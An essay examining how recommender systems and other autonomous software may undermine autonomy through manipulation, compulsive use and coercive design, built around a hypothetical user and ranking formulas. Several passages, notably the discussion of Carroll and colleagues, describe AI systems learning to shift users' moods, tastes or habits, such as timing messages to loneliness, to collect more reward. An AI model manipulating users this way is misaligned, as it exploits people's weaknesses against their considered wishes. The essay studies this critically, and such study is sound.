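# Manipulation, Addiction and Coercion: How Autonomous Technologies Can Undermine Human Autonomy

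## Autonomy, and how a system that selects what people see can affect it

Personal autonomy is a person's effective capacity to govern their own life. Most of the philosophy on the subject treats other people as the threat, such as a domineering parent, a swindler or an oppressive state. A newer literature is about software. Programs now select much of what people watch, read and buy, and the companies running them often earn more when people click, keep watching, pay or stay. The worry is that such software can reduce people's autonomy through manipulation, compulsive use or coercion.

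An ordinary evening can involve a little manipulation, addiction and coercion. For example, a woman named Marta might open a video app at nine o'clock to learn how to adjust a bicycle brake. The video takes six minutes. Another starts automatically, then another, whose title promises a shocking ending that never comes. From about half past nine she thinks she should stop, but she keeps watching until eleven. Annoyed, she decides to close her account, but the option is four menus deep. The app asks for her reasons, offers her a pause instead, asks for her password, and sends a code to an email address she no longer uses, so she gives up.

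The title may be manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's decision-making or exploits weaknesses in it. The ninety minutes after half past nine look like compulsive use, which continues against the person's own considered wish to stop or cut down. The obstacles at the end raise the question of coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening them or by removing every acceptable alternative. These are working definitions, and philosophers dispute their boundaries.

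They are also fairly demanding, and one evening probably does not meet them. Marta may have had a pleasant two hours and felt a little guilty, but a late night is a long way from behavioural addiction, a clinical term for compulsive behaviour, without a drug, that causes serious and lasting impairment. The app did not clearly coerce her either, since she could have recovered the old e-mail address or removed the app from her phone. It is safer to say that she encountered coercive design, which forces an action or makes refusing or leaving very difficult. Such design may or may not amount to full coercion, depending on the case.

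### Authenticity and agency

A misleading title and a buried menu can both raise concerns about autonomy, but of different kinds. The philosopher Carina Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, found that policy documents on AI used the word "autonomy" for different concerns. Some called for protecting people from deception and manipulation. Others called for preserving people's power to decide, such as a passenger's ability to overrule a driverless car, so a rule that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the other.

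Her solution was to divide autonomy into two parts. Authenticity, or internal autonomy, requires that the beliefs, values, motivations and reasons a person acts on are in a relevant sense their own, and not the product of manipulative or distorting influence. Agency, or external autonomy, requires that the person can act on those beliefs and values, which implies having meaningful options. The test for authenticity is whether the use of a system unduly distorts someone's beliefs, motivations or decisions. The test for agency is whether it limits basic liberties or opportunities, or stops people from carrying out decisions that matter in their lives.

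Prunkl places manipulation under authenticity, alongside deception and "adaptive preference formation", in which people adjust what they want to what is available. Her examples under agency include a biased algorithm that keeps patients from health care, surveillance that restricts freedom, and the slow loss of competence in people who hand over too many of their decisions.

Coercion belongs with agency because it acts on a person's options. According to Laitinen and Sahlgren's *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (2021), a coercer removes meaningful options, or makes an offer nobody could refuse, but leaves the victim's reasoning alone, whereas a manipulator interferes with that reasoning. The paper concludes that most recommendation software is not coercive. When Spotify suggests a song, nobody has to play it. This seems right, and it means that coercion is more likely to be found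 in the consent screens users see before they reach the feed, or in the options they have for leaving, than in the feed itself.

Compulsive use is missing from Prunkl's lists, but it affects both internal and external autonomy. Its effect on internal autonomy involves second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to keep scrolling. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) takes this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that people act as themselves when they act on desires they reflectively endorse. Frankfurt's stock example of failure is the unwilling addict. If Marta's evening was compulsive, she kept watching because of a desire she would rather not have had, so her internal autonomy suffered. In that case her external autonomy suffered too, because she had decided to stop and did not manage to. The off button was within reach, but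 agency in Prunkl's sense is the ability to act on one's values, and having options is only one condition of it.

Prunkl points to a standard of authenticity from the philosopher John Christman, under which a decision or desire is authentic if and only if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. Showing manipulation therefore requires finding out whether people endorse what they did when they get the chance to think it over, not just observing their behavior.

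How much an interference affects autonomy also depends on the importance of what it interferes with. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from Charles Taylor, who observed that a red light interferes with a driver's activities but hardly violates the driver's autonomy, while a restriction on religious practice does. Losing half an hour to a video app is closer to the red light, but losing two hours of sleep or study a night for years would be much more serious.

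### What makes a technology autonomous

Engineers use "autonomous" in a less demanding sense. Laitinen and Sahlgren speak of "functional autonomy", the capacity to operate without outside control, which bees and robot vacuum cleaners have too. Human self-government includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, which a robot vacuum cleaner cannot do.

Here, an autonomous system is software that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a set goal and learns from the results. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) gives the fullest account. The program it describes uses a model of its environment to choose actions that serve its goal, and collects information to update the model. It interacts with a person in a cycle. First, the program chooses among the available actions, such as which videos to display, and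 perhaps also in what order and when. The person then responds by clicking, watching or leaving. That response reveals something about the person's knowledge and preferences, and determines how much reward the program receives for its choice. The program adjusts its estimates and the cycle starts again.

Burr and colleagues single out programs whose reward depends on a person's actions, so that influencing the person can increase the reward. In a simple video service, the goal might be the highest expected click-through rate, the probability that a person clicks on what the program displays. A printed television schedule also selects what people see, but it has no feedback and cannot learn. A thermostat has a goal and feedback, but it controls a room's temperature rather than a person's decisions. The person and the program in effect cooperate when their interests coincide and partly compete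 when their interests differ. Marta wanted a working brake by ten past nine, but a program rewarded for viewing time would have kept collecting reward until eleven.

The system can keep her up even if no employee decided that it should. People at the company set the goal and the range of permitted actions, and the learning process determines which actions work on which users. In some mathematical models, such a system even achieves its goal better by changing its users' tastes.

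Human autonomy does not always shrink when a machine's "autonomy" grows, however. Prunkl argues this in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI* with the example of Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to buy her groceries and choose what he likes. Sarah has delegated the task knowingly and voluntarily, and has given up no autonomy. The same is true of handing a task to software. Nobody could search a catalogue of millions of videos unaided, so Marta loses little by leaving the search to a program. The case would be different if John earned a commission on everything Sarah ate. Prunkl grants that social media algorithms can manipulate people into staying longer than they would approve of on reflection. She attributes the danger to how companies design and use such systems, and to the unpredictability of some of them, rather than to their operating without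 supervision.

### From millions of items to one screen

A recommender system is software that decides which of very many items a person sees first and next. Companies keep most of the details secret, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together a common pattern from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The process usually has four stages, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives the same four.

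**Moderation.** Automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them to be ranked lower later. This stage typically treats all users alike.

**Candidate selection.** A quick, rough procedure picks about 500 items that might interest the user from those that remain, which may number in the billions. On a feed built around followed accounts, the candidates are mostly those accounts' recent posts. Elsewhere, the platform often uses a small, fast model that imitates the larger one in the next stage. According to the documentation in xAI's *X algorithm*, the social network X does both, with one component fetching posts from accounts the user follows and another searching everyone else's. The platform never scores the items it leaves out at this stage, so the user has no chance to choose or reject them.

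**Ranking.** The system gives each candidate a score meant to reflect the value of showing it to this person now. In most systems, the score depends mainly on predicted engagement, which is measured behaviour such as clicks, shares, replies and viewing time. Companies build many systems to increase engagement. Machine-learning models trained on records of past behaviour estimate how likely the person is to respond in each of these ways. Roughly speaking, they base these estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts.

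Ranking scores each item separately, so the top ten may all be about the same quarrel. A last step, re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole before the platform shows the top items. For instance, Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author. Such variety can also serve engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute observes that a monotonous feed may hold people better in the short term but wear out their interest over a longer period.

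### Scoring two posts

The ranking stage comes down to simple arithmetic. Brown reproduces an illustrative formula from Thorburn and colleagues, and its engagement part runs as follows, where Pr(like) stands for the predicted probability that the person will like the post:

Score = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time)

Suppose two videos have reached this stage on Marta's phone. One is a guide to adjusting gears, a sensible next topic after the brakes. The other shows two strangers shouting at each other in a car park. The predictions below are invented, and viewing time is in minutes.

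| Predicted response | Weight | Gear guide | Points | Car-park quarrel | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Viewing time | 4 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.0 | 4.00 |
| **Score** | | | **1.56** | | **4.75** |

The quarrel scores three times as high as the guide, although Marta is four times as likely to press "like" on the guide. Most of the quarrel's score comes from viewing time, the only response in the table that doesn't require her to press anything. If the company had counted only likes, the guide would have ranked first. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights, which reflect the company's goals. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube prioritizes watch time, while TikTok prioritizes time spent in the app and whether people come back. A response such as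 tapping "See Fewer Posts Like This" can also have a negative weight.

Real platforms also weigh quality, and Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Their full formula subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news, and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. If the platform's classifier gives the quarrel video a 30 per cent chance of being clickbait, the video loses 3 points but still ranks above the guide, with a score of 1.75. At 40 per cent, its score drops to 0.75 and the guide ranks higher. Such penalties can change what people see. But they do not measure what Marta wants for herself, and an honest, well-made and absorbing video at half past ten would receive no penalty.

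Some real weights are public. When Twitter released its engagement formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described the release as a first for a major social media platform. The formula used the method above, multiplying each predicted probability by a weight and adding up the results. X, as Twitter is now called, still uses a weighted sum in its newer system but makes the predictions differently. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, on the January 2026 release, describes a model adapted from the Grok-1 chatbot that predicts engagement without hand-specified features. On 13 August 2026, X also published the weights it uses. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like and that negative reactions lower the score.

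Each weight multiplies a probability, so a weight of 40 does not by itself mean a large effect on the score. If people copy a link one hundredth as often as they like a post, copying adds less than half as much to the average score as liking does. Readers commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Even if it is, outsiders cannot tell from the code alone how it affects people. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this complaint about the 2023 release, arguing that how far a given boost spreads a post depends on the user and the post, and that only the company could have tested this.

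### What viewing time leaves out

The formula has no term for whether Marta would, on reflection, be glad she watched. Brown asks what a recommender can learn when somebody skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The person may like such videos and want more, or the clip may have caught their eye even though they think watching such things is a waste of time. They may have been hate-watching, or a spouse may have started talking and nobody was looking at the screen. The recommender records the same signal in every case. Brown compares this to the economist Amartya Sen's argument that choices do not reveal preferences. An observer who sees a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

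Brown concludes from this that current recommenders set people against their own second-order desires "by design". This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The twelve-second example shows that behaviour is a poor guide to considered wishes, but a feed that follows behaviour will still suit people whose habits and considered wishes agree. How often the two disagree, and how much the feed widens the gap, are empirical questions. Companies could also ask people what they want to see, a remedy Brown favours.

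Brown also allows that a feed can help people to be themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Drawing conclusions about oneself from recommendations is risky, because users cannot see why an item was recommended, and it may be only a guess based on their postcode. Still, a system that selects what people see can increase internal autonomy as well as reduce it.

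Viewing records would show what Marta did that evening but not what she endorses, and she might not report an influence she never noticed. Researchers need philosophical argument to settle what would count as a loss of autonomy, and mathematical models to work out when a system would gain by causing one. To find out whether and how often this happens to real people, they need experiments, observation, surveys and company records.

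## Philosophical arguments about manipulation, compulsion and coercion

Marta never closed her account. One Sunday, a few weeks after the evening with the brake video, she puts her phone down at half past nine to read a book. Ten minutes later the screen lights up with "Lena is watching this now." Lena is a friend, and she really is watching it. Marta doesn't know that the app holds its messages to her until late on Sundays, because its records show that she opens more of them then. She does so because she feels lonely on Sunday nights.

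Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has manipulated her, and which answer we accept determines what evidence would show that a real service manipulates its users.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's especially influential *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Persuasion and coercion are both done openly. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can examine, and an armed robber openly threatens the victim. People who have been manipulated tend to find out only afterwards, if at all, and then feel played.

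A manipulator can lie to people, but can also influence them without changing their beliefs, by targeting their desires, emotions or cognitive biases, the unreliable mental short cuts that everyone uses. A cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, although the benefit may justify it. A nutrition label is not manipulative, since it openly helps people think.

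Susser and colleagues argue that software is unusually well suited to hidden influence because behavioural records reveal when a person is vulnerable, the interface can change for each person, and people stop noticing devices they use every day. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook replied that it had never used this to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could. Uber reminded drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings goal.

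In the paper's closest case to Marta's, a psychiatrist advertises to people with suspected depression only at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. Marta knows that the notification is meant to bring her back to the app, but not why it arrives when it does, and she could hardly find out. So, unlike a message that her video had finished uploading, her notification looks manipulative too, provided that somebody intended to exploit her weakness.

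It is less clear how much has to be hidden. Sahebi and Formosa (2022), in *Social Media and its Negative Impacts on Autonomy*, apply the account to an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections, in which messages about voting changed what people did. They call it manipulation because the messaging was outside users' awareness. But the messages appeared at the top of the feed and openly encouraged people to vote. Users just did not know they were in an experiment. If that is enough for manipulation, every poster that an advertiser has tested on a sample audience without their knowledge is also manipulative.

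In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues against the requirement that manipulation be hidden. He borrows the case of a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents "will be sick with fear". She cancels the trip, even though she may see exactly what he is doing. Another case is that of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why and does her best to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her lack of interest in having children.

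Klenk also points out an odd consequence of the view that manipulation must be hidden. A car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would be manipulating her only if she failed to notice, so the natural remedy would be to train customers to be more alert rather than to restrain salesmen.

Susser and colleagues answer part of this. Once people know about an influence, they can allow for it like any other, so the open guilt-tripper has probably tried to manipulate and failed. That seems right about a customer who laughs at the salesman, but it doesn't fit Zaire, because the advertisements work on her. A defender might say that she understands targeting in general but cannot tell what any particular advertisement did to her. Most people are probably in the same position with their feeds. But then an influence can be more or less hidden, and more or less manipulative, a possibility that Susser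 and colleagues themselves raise.

### Trickery and carelessness

Robert Noggle argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, and that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and an emotion should fit the situation. On this account, manipulation need not be secret. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by planting false beliefs and by stirring up jealousy that the facts do not warrant. *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains that, on Noggle's view, the standards are the manipulator's own, so someone who spreads panic about a danger he sincerely believes in is not manipulating anybody, however wrong he is.

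Everything in Marta's notification is true, so any trick most likely lies in the word "now", which suggests urgency even though the video will still be there tomorrow. If the designers know this and chose the word to make her feel a groundless urgency, they are tricking her. If Lena were instead broadcasting live from her own wedding, the same word at the same minute would draw Marta's attention to something that deserves it. That would not be a trick, even though how the timing was chosen would still be hidden from her.

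Noggle's account has difficulty explaining manipulation through pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are ordinary examples of manipulation. These need not involve any faulty belief or feeling, since a friend's threat to sulk, for example, may be sincere. Some philosophers respond by defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases but leaves it unclear what the two have in common. Under that definition, an app that sent Marta the same honest reminder nine times a day would be manipulative only because it pressured her.

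Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On this view, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, but disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for responding that way. The manipulator would have chosen the method even if it revealed none. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because people kept picturing someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

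This account fits a program that picks messages by their predicted chance of being opened. Suppose the highest-scoring message had been "The mechanic has answered your question about brake cables." That would give Marta an excellent reason to open the app, but the message would still count as manipulative, because the program would have sent a different one if another had scored higher. The account doesn't depend on how much Marta knows, so it also applies to Zaire's case.

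The drawback of this account is that it counts as manipulative nearly everything in a feed ranked purely by engagement, as well as a parent who distracts a toddler to get a coat on. Klenk accepts this, treating manipulation as a morally neutral category that is often permissible and may even include coercion. But then calling something manipulative no longer implies that anything has gone wrong, and showing that Marta has lost anything by reading the mechanic's answer requires a further argument.

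Each account requires different evidence. To establish hidden influence, a researcher has to find out what users knew and what they could have discovered. To establish trickery, a researcher has to compare what users came to believe or feel with what the facts warranted, and also needs some idea of what the designers thought. A researcher could in principle establish carelessness from the system's objective and the company's records, without questioning users.

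### Manipulated and still autonomous

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that manipulation does not undermine autonomy by definition, in the way that bachelors are unmarried by definition. They therefore reject the inference, which many writers make, that a practice undermines autonomy because it is manipulative. On their view, manipulation may often undermine autonomy, but whether it does in a given case has to be investigated.

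Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, built by a man who values autonomy above everything. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where social convention may have shaped those goals, and prompts them to reconsider, partly in light of what its algorithm classifies as good reasons. Cordula uses it avidly. She stops seeing several old friends, whose company now seems merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She responds to reasons and endorses her new life, but the app still seems to have an overpowering influence on her. Klenk and Hancock conclude that she is both manipulated and autonomous. They also argue more generally that whenever people endorse what they do, one can ask where the endorsement came from, then where its grounds came from, and so on without end. Manipulation can enter at any point in that chain, so a theory that required every link to be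 free of manipulation would leave nobody autonomous.

Klenk and Hancock partly misread their opponents. They take them to define manipulation as influence that keeps people from slowing down and reflecting, but the phrase comes from a remark about the benefits of nutrition labels. They are right, though, that Susser and colleagues see a very tight link between manipulation and harm. On that view, manipulation always harms people, even when it leads them to their own goals, because it damages the process of deciding. For example, someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about why.

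This suggests a reply about Cordula, which depends on whether the app's influence on her was hidden. If the algorithm secretly steered her away from her friends because isolated users open the app more often, she would presumably be appalled to learn this. Christman's theory of autonomy includes a historical condition, under which a value is a person's own only if she would not resist having acquired it once she understood how she did. Cordula's new values would not meet this condition. If instead she read the app's suggestions, understood where they came from and agreed, she was not manipulated in Susser and colleagues' sense, because nothing was hidden. She is not clearly both manipulated and fully autonomous in either case. Christman's condition also weakens the regress objection somewhat, because it concerns how a value arose and does not require a person to endorse each of her endorsements.

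The reply works only for a narrow definition of manipulation. If careless influence counts as manipulation, people can be manipulated without losing any autonomy, as Marta is by the mechanic's answer. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define the word. Losses of autonomy also vary in size. Sahebi and Formosa distinguish episodic autonomy, which concerns a single choice, from programmatic autonomy, which concerns a person's ability to carry out a plan of life. The example of one Sunday evening involves episodic autonomy. Whichever definition one prefers, it seems sound to follow Klenk and Hancock's advice and test whether people's autonomy has suffered, rather than assume it has because the influence is called manipulation.

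### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intention, and so does Noggle, as Werner (2024) notes in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Yet perhaps nobody at Marta's video company thought about loneliness. Engineers rewarded a program for opened messages, and the program learned at what hour to send them.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to check for this incentive is to draw a causal diagram. If the system's choices affect the user's mood, habits or preferences, and these in turn affect how much reward the system collects later, then the system can gain by changing the user. How far ahead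 the system looks matters a good deal, because a long series of recommendations might make someone an addict even though no single one can. A weak or badly trained system may never exploit the incentive, so finding one does not prove that the system has influenced anyone.

Intent is the hardest of the four. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not refer to a mind. One proposal they discuss, inspired by criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Another proposal tests for intent by changing the consequences of the system's actions and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

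For the second test, suppose Marta changes jobs and starts opening messages at breakfast. If the app's messages move to breakfast too, the Sunday timing was no accident. It would have been an accident, even though it worked, if the program had only been trying random hours to collect data. But the test would show only that the program adjusts to when she opens messages. To show that it exploits loneliness, a researcher would have to separate her lonely hours from her merely idle ones and check when the program sends more messages.

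Covertness and harm are also hard to measure. Asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes, and the engineers may not understand what their system is doing. Harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, so measuring it requires an estimate of how the person would have changed without the influence. For Marta, the estimate depends on whether the alternative is a feed in date order, a rival's app or no app. Carroll and colleagues concede that choosing the alternative involves value judgements.

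They also suggest that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. This is too simple, because Zaire knows about the baby advertisements and does not accept them, but nobody is coercing her.

One can probably call Marta's case manipulation without deciding whether software has intentions. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* concentrates on whether an influence is accidental. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, for whom a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that rewards a program for opened messages, lets it search for whatever works, and never checks what it has found fits that description well. On Baron's view, the people running the company can have manipulated Marta even if the program itself is incapable of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues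 also insist that designers remain responsible for unforeseen behaviour.

### The unwilling addict and the feed

Compulsion raises a problem of conflict within a person, rather than of how an influence reaches them. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay is still the usual starting point. His unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one to refrain. He also has a second-order desire that the desire to refrain should win. The craving wins anyway, and he is a helpless bystander to what he does. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, whose craving is just as strong but who is happy to have it and would try to restore it if it faded. Records of their drug purchases would not show this difference.

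Brown argues that a recommender is in much the same position as that dealer. He calls the agreement between first-order and second-order desires "volitional alignment". In one of his examples, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, and her attendance would make her seem content, but she does not endorse her desire to be a lawyer and truly wants to paint.

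Brown's argument is forceful because behaviour shows which desire a person acted on, even if it cannot show which desire she endorses. When Marta's habits conflict with her considered wishes, a feed trained on records of her behaviour will tend to serve her habits because those are what the records contain, even if the feed was not designed to work against her better judgement.

Still, acting against a second-order desire is not always compulsion. Someone who regrets eating a second slice of cake could have stopped, whereas Frankfurt's addict could not. Marta was somewhere in between on the night of the brake video, since she would have got off the sofa if the doorbell had rung. How hard it is to stop depends partly on how a technology is designed. Sahebi and Formosa list three features that they believe fuel addiction to social media: unpredictable rewards, like those of a slot machine;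 buttons that feed the desire for social approval; and endless scrolling, which removes natural stopping points. Endless scrolling connects most clearly to Frankfurt's theory, because a stopping point is an occasion to ask oneself whether to continue. Whether these features cause clinical addiction is an empirical question.

The obvious objection is that many heavy users are willing. A retired man might watch chess videos for six hours a day and say, on calm reflection, that these are the best hours he has. On Frankfurt's theory, his desire to watch is his own because he endorses it, and the number of hours he spends doesn't show otherwise.

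One answer is that the feed may have produced the endorsement as well as the habit. Sahebi and Formosa describe a young woman who picks up an ideal of beauty from what algorithms show her, then buys the cosmetics that targeted advertisements offer to help her achieve it. They say that she would not endorse the ideal if she understood how she came to hold it. That may be true, but she is a hypothetical person, and they are assuming her response. Tastes often have unflattering origins. The chess lover may have taken up the game to impress a girl. If critics may reject an endorsement whenever they dislike where it came from, they can dismiss anyone's satisfaction. It would be fairer to tell the man how the feed chose his videos, give him time to think, and see whether he changes his mind.

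Brown thinks that recommenders can also do good. To act on their second-order desires, people must know what those desires are, and a feed can help them find out, as it did for the BBC journalist Ellie House. He adds two invented cases. Hao, a bisexual man long married to a woman, begins to take his bisexuality more seriously as his feed fills with material for LGBTQ+ people. Farah, a progressive Muslim, keeps getting posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one and starts to avoid her conservative relatives, but the system actually chose the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live.

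Another philosopher, Casey Doyle, objects to accepting an algorithm's conclusions about one's own mind on trust. Brown replies that Hao doesn't do this, since the feed only prompts a question that he answers for himself. This reply is convincing about Hao, but Farah comes much closer to accepting the algorithm's conclusions on trust, and she loses some family ties as a result. Brown proposes that recommender systems include explanations with their recommendations, so that Farah could learn whether "users like you" meant people with her habits or people with her postcode.

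His other remedy, giving users more control, can work against self-discovery. House was unlikely to ask for a "sapphic" playlist before she suspected that she might want one. But control can help people act on desires they already know they have. John Danaher wrote the chapter *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* (2019) with the help of a program that blocked his access to more distracting programs. Although the program restricted his options, it made him more autonomous because he had chosen the restriction to help him finish the chapter.

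### Threats, offers and the choice of baseline

It would be different if a company imposed a blocker on Danaher, and explaining why requires an account of coercion. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) begins by distinguishing threats from offers. A person makes a threat by proposing to make someone worse off unless they comply, and an offer by proposing to make them better off if they do. Threats can coerce, but offers normally do not. Telling the two apart requires a baseline for judging whether someone would be worse or better off.

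Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal or morally expected course of events, and he recognized that these two baselines can differ. Suppose a slave-owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings at all. In another case, a drug dealer tells a regular customer that from today he will supply the drug only if the customer beats somebody up. This is a threat compared with the normal course of events, in which the dealer sells the drug for money. The same proposal from a stranger would be an offer. When the two baselines differ, Nozick suggested using the one the recipient prefers, which makes both the slave-owner's and the regular dealer's proposals threats.

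Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies on a moral baseline throughout. For Wertheimer, a proposal coerces people if and only if it would make them worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable alternative to giving in.

Marta's video service used to be free of advertising, but now she must sit through a thirty-second advertisement she cannot skip before each video. Compared with having no such service, the company is offering her a video in exchange for half a minute of attention, but compared with last month, she is worse off. She prefers last month's arrangement, so Nozick's rule implies that the company is threatening her. By the same reasoning, a free museum threatens its visitors when it starts charging for entry, which is hard to believe. Wertheimer's test gives a more sensible result. Neither of its conditions holds, because Marta has no right to free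 videos without advertisements and can read about brakes elsewhere.

Small changes to the case change our judgment of it. If Marta has paid for a year without advertisements and they appear before the year is over, the company wrongs her by making her worse off than she has a right to be. It still does not coerce her if she can easily cancel and get her money back. But if a father is trying to open a first-aid video for his choking baby, he has no reasonable alternative to sitting through a thirty-second advertisement. Whether the company coerces him then depends on what it owes to people in his position, which a definition of coercion does not settle.

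### Adequate options

People can also lack choices without anyone having threatened them. Joseph Raz's theory of autonomy, which Danaher adopts, therefore treats having options and being independent as separate conditions. Autonomous people must be rational enough to plan, have adequate options, and be free from coercion and manipulation by others.

A person can have many options without having adequate ones. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, who can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but whose choices are all trivial. He also imagined a woman on an island hunted by a fierce animal, whose every choice is a matter of survival. Neither has adequate options, because a life of one's own takes a variety of choices, some important and some not. A feed with ten million videos may therefore do little to make Marta's options more adequate.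 But the feed also sorts the videos for her, and Danaher warns against overstating the harm that recommenders do to people's options. The unskippable advertisement barely matters by Raz's standard, because it takes half a minute and doesn't change the rest of her life.

The case is more serious when everyone Marta knows uses the service. Suppose her friends arrange everything in one app, including birthdays, lifts and childcare. The company announces that members must let it use their contacts and messages for advertising or lose their accounts. By Nozick's normal baseline, this is a threat to existing members, who expected to continue on the old terms, like the regular dealer's new condition, but an offer to newcomers. Wertheimer would ask whether members have a right to the old terms, which depends on contracts, the law and what people may fairly demand of one another.

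Another baseline is a world in which the app never existed. In that world, Marta's friends would have telephoned her. Now they don't, so anyone outside the app is worse off than if nobody had invented it. Yet no one threatened her with this. Her friends moved to the app one at a time, for good reasons of their own. Danaher describes something similar in insurance. An insurer offers a discount to drivers who agree to electronic monitoring. As more drivers accept, refusing may start to affect the premium, so that the offer comes to work as a threat.

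Raz's condition fits this better than any test for threats, because it does not require anyone to be at fault. If Marta would lose most of her social life by leaving the app, her options are inadequate whoever is to blame. Sahebi and Formosa similarly argue that people in some social circles and professions cannot reasonably refuse to join a platform, so their agreement to its terms is not fully autonomous. They argue that a company exploits these people if it uses their position to take more than a fair share. Users also do not know what they are agreeing to, because short terms leave out what matters and few people can follow long ones. Patients do not fully understand their treatment either, but they have grounds to trust their doctors, who owe them a duty of care. Sahebi and Formosa say that social media companies have no such duty to their users.

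The comparison with doctors is good. The claim about refusal is weaker, because "missing out" can mean very different things. A mother who leaves the group in which the school announces closures loses something she needs, while someone who misses the photographs of a party does not, and may be happier for it. Sahebi and Formosa make a conditional claim that if refusing would make people in certain circles miss too many important opportunities, they may be unable to reasonably reject the terms. Whether people can leave such services easily is an empirical question.

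The same is true of most of the conditions in these arguments. Philosophers can say what would make Marta's notification manipulative, but not how many people receive one like it or how many would mind if they knew about the timing. They can distinguish the unwilling addict from the chess lover without knowing which is more typical of people who watch for six hours a day.

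## Mathematical models of systems that gain from changing their users

With a mathematical model, researchers can determine whether a system would collect more reward by changing its users than by leaving them as they were, given its goal, its permitted actions and a rule for how people respond. The answer follows strictly from these assumptions, so disputes about the models are mostly about whether real people follow the rule. How many people resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a later question that no formula can answer.

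### Where an influence enters a decision

Burr and colleagues start from the standard formula of decision theory, which can describe a person or a program:

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

Here a is one action from the set A of available actions, sᵢ is the present state of the world around the person or program, and each sⱼ is a possible next state. P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) is the probability of reaching sⱼ if the person or program takes action a, and U(a, sⱼ) is the utility of that outcome, a number for how good it would be. Σⱼ means summing over all possible next states. The total, EU, is the action's expected utility, and the rational choice is the action with the highest expected utility.

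Suppose Marta has just finished a video and can either watch the next one or stop. She gives the next video a 30 per cent chance of being good, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 70 per cent chance of being dull, which would be worth −2. Watching has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6. If stopping is worth 1, she watches.

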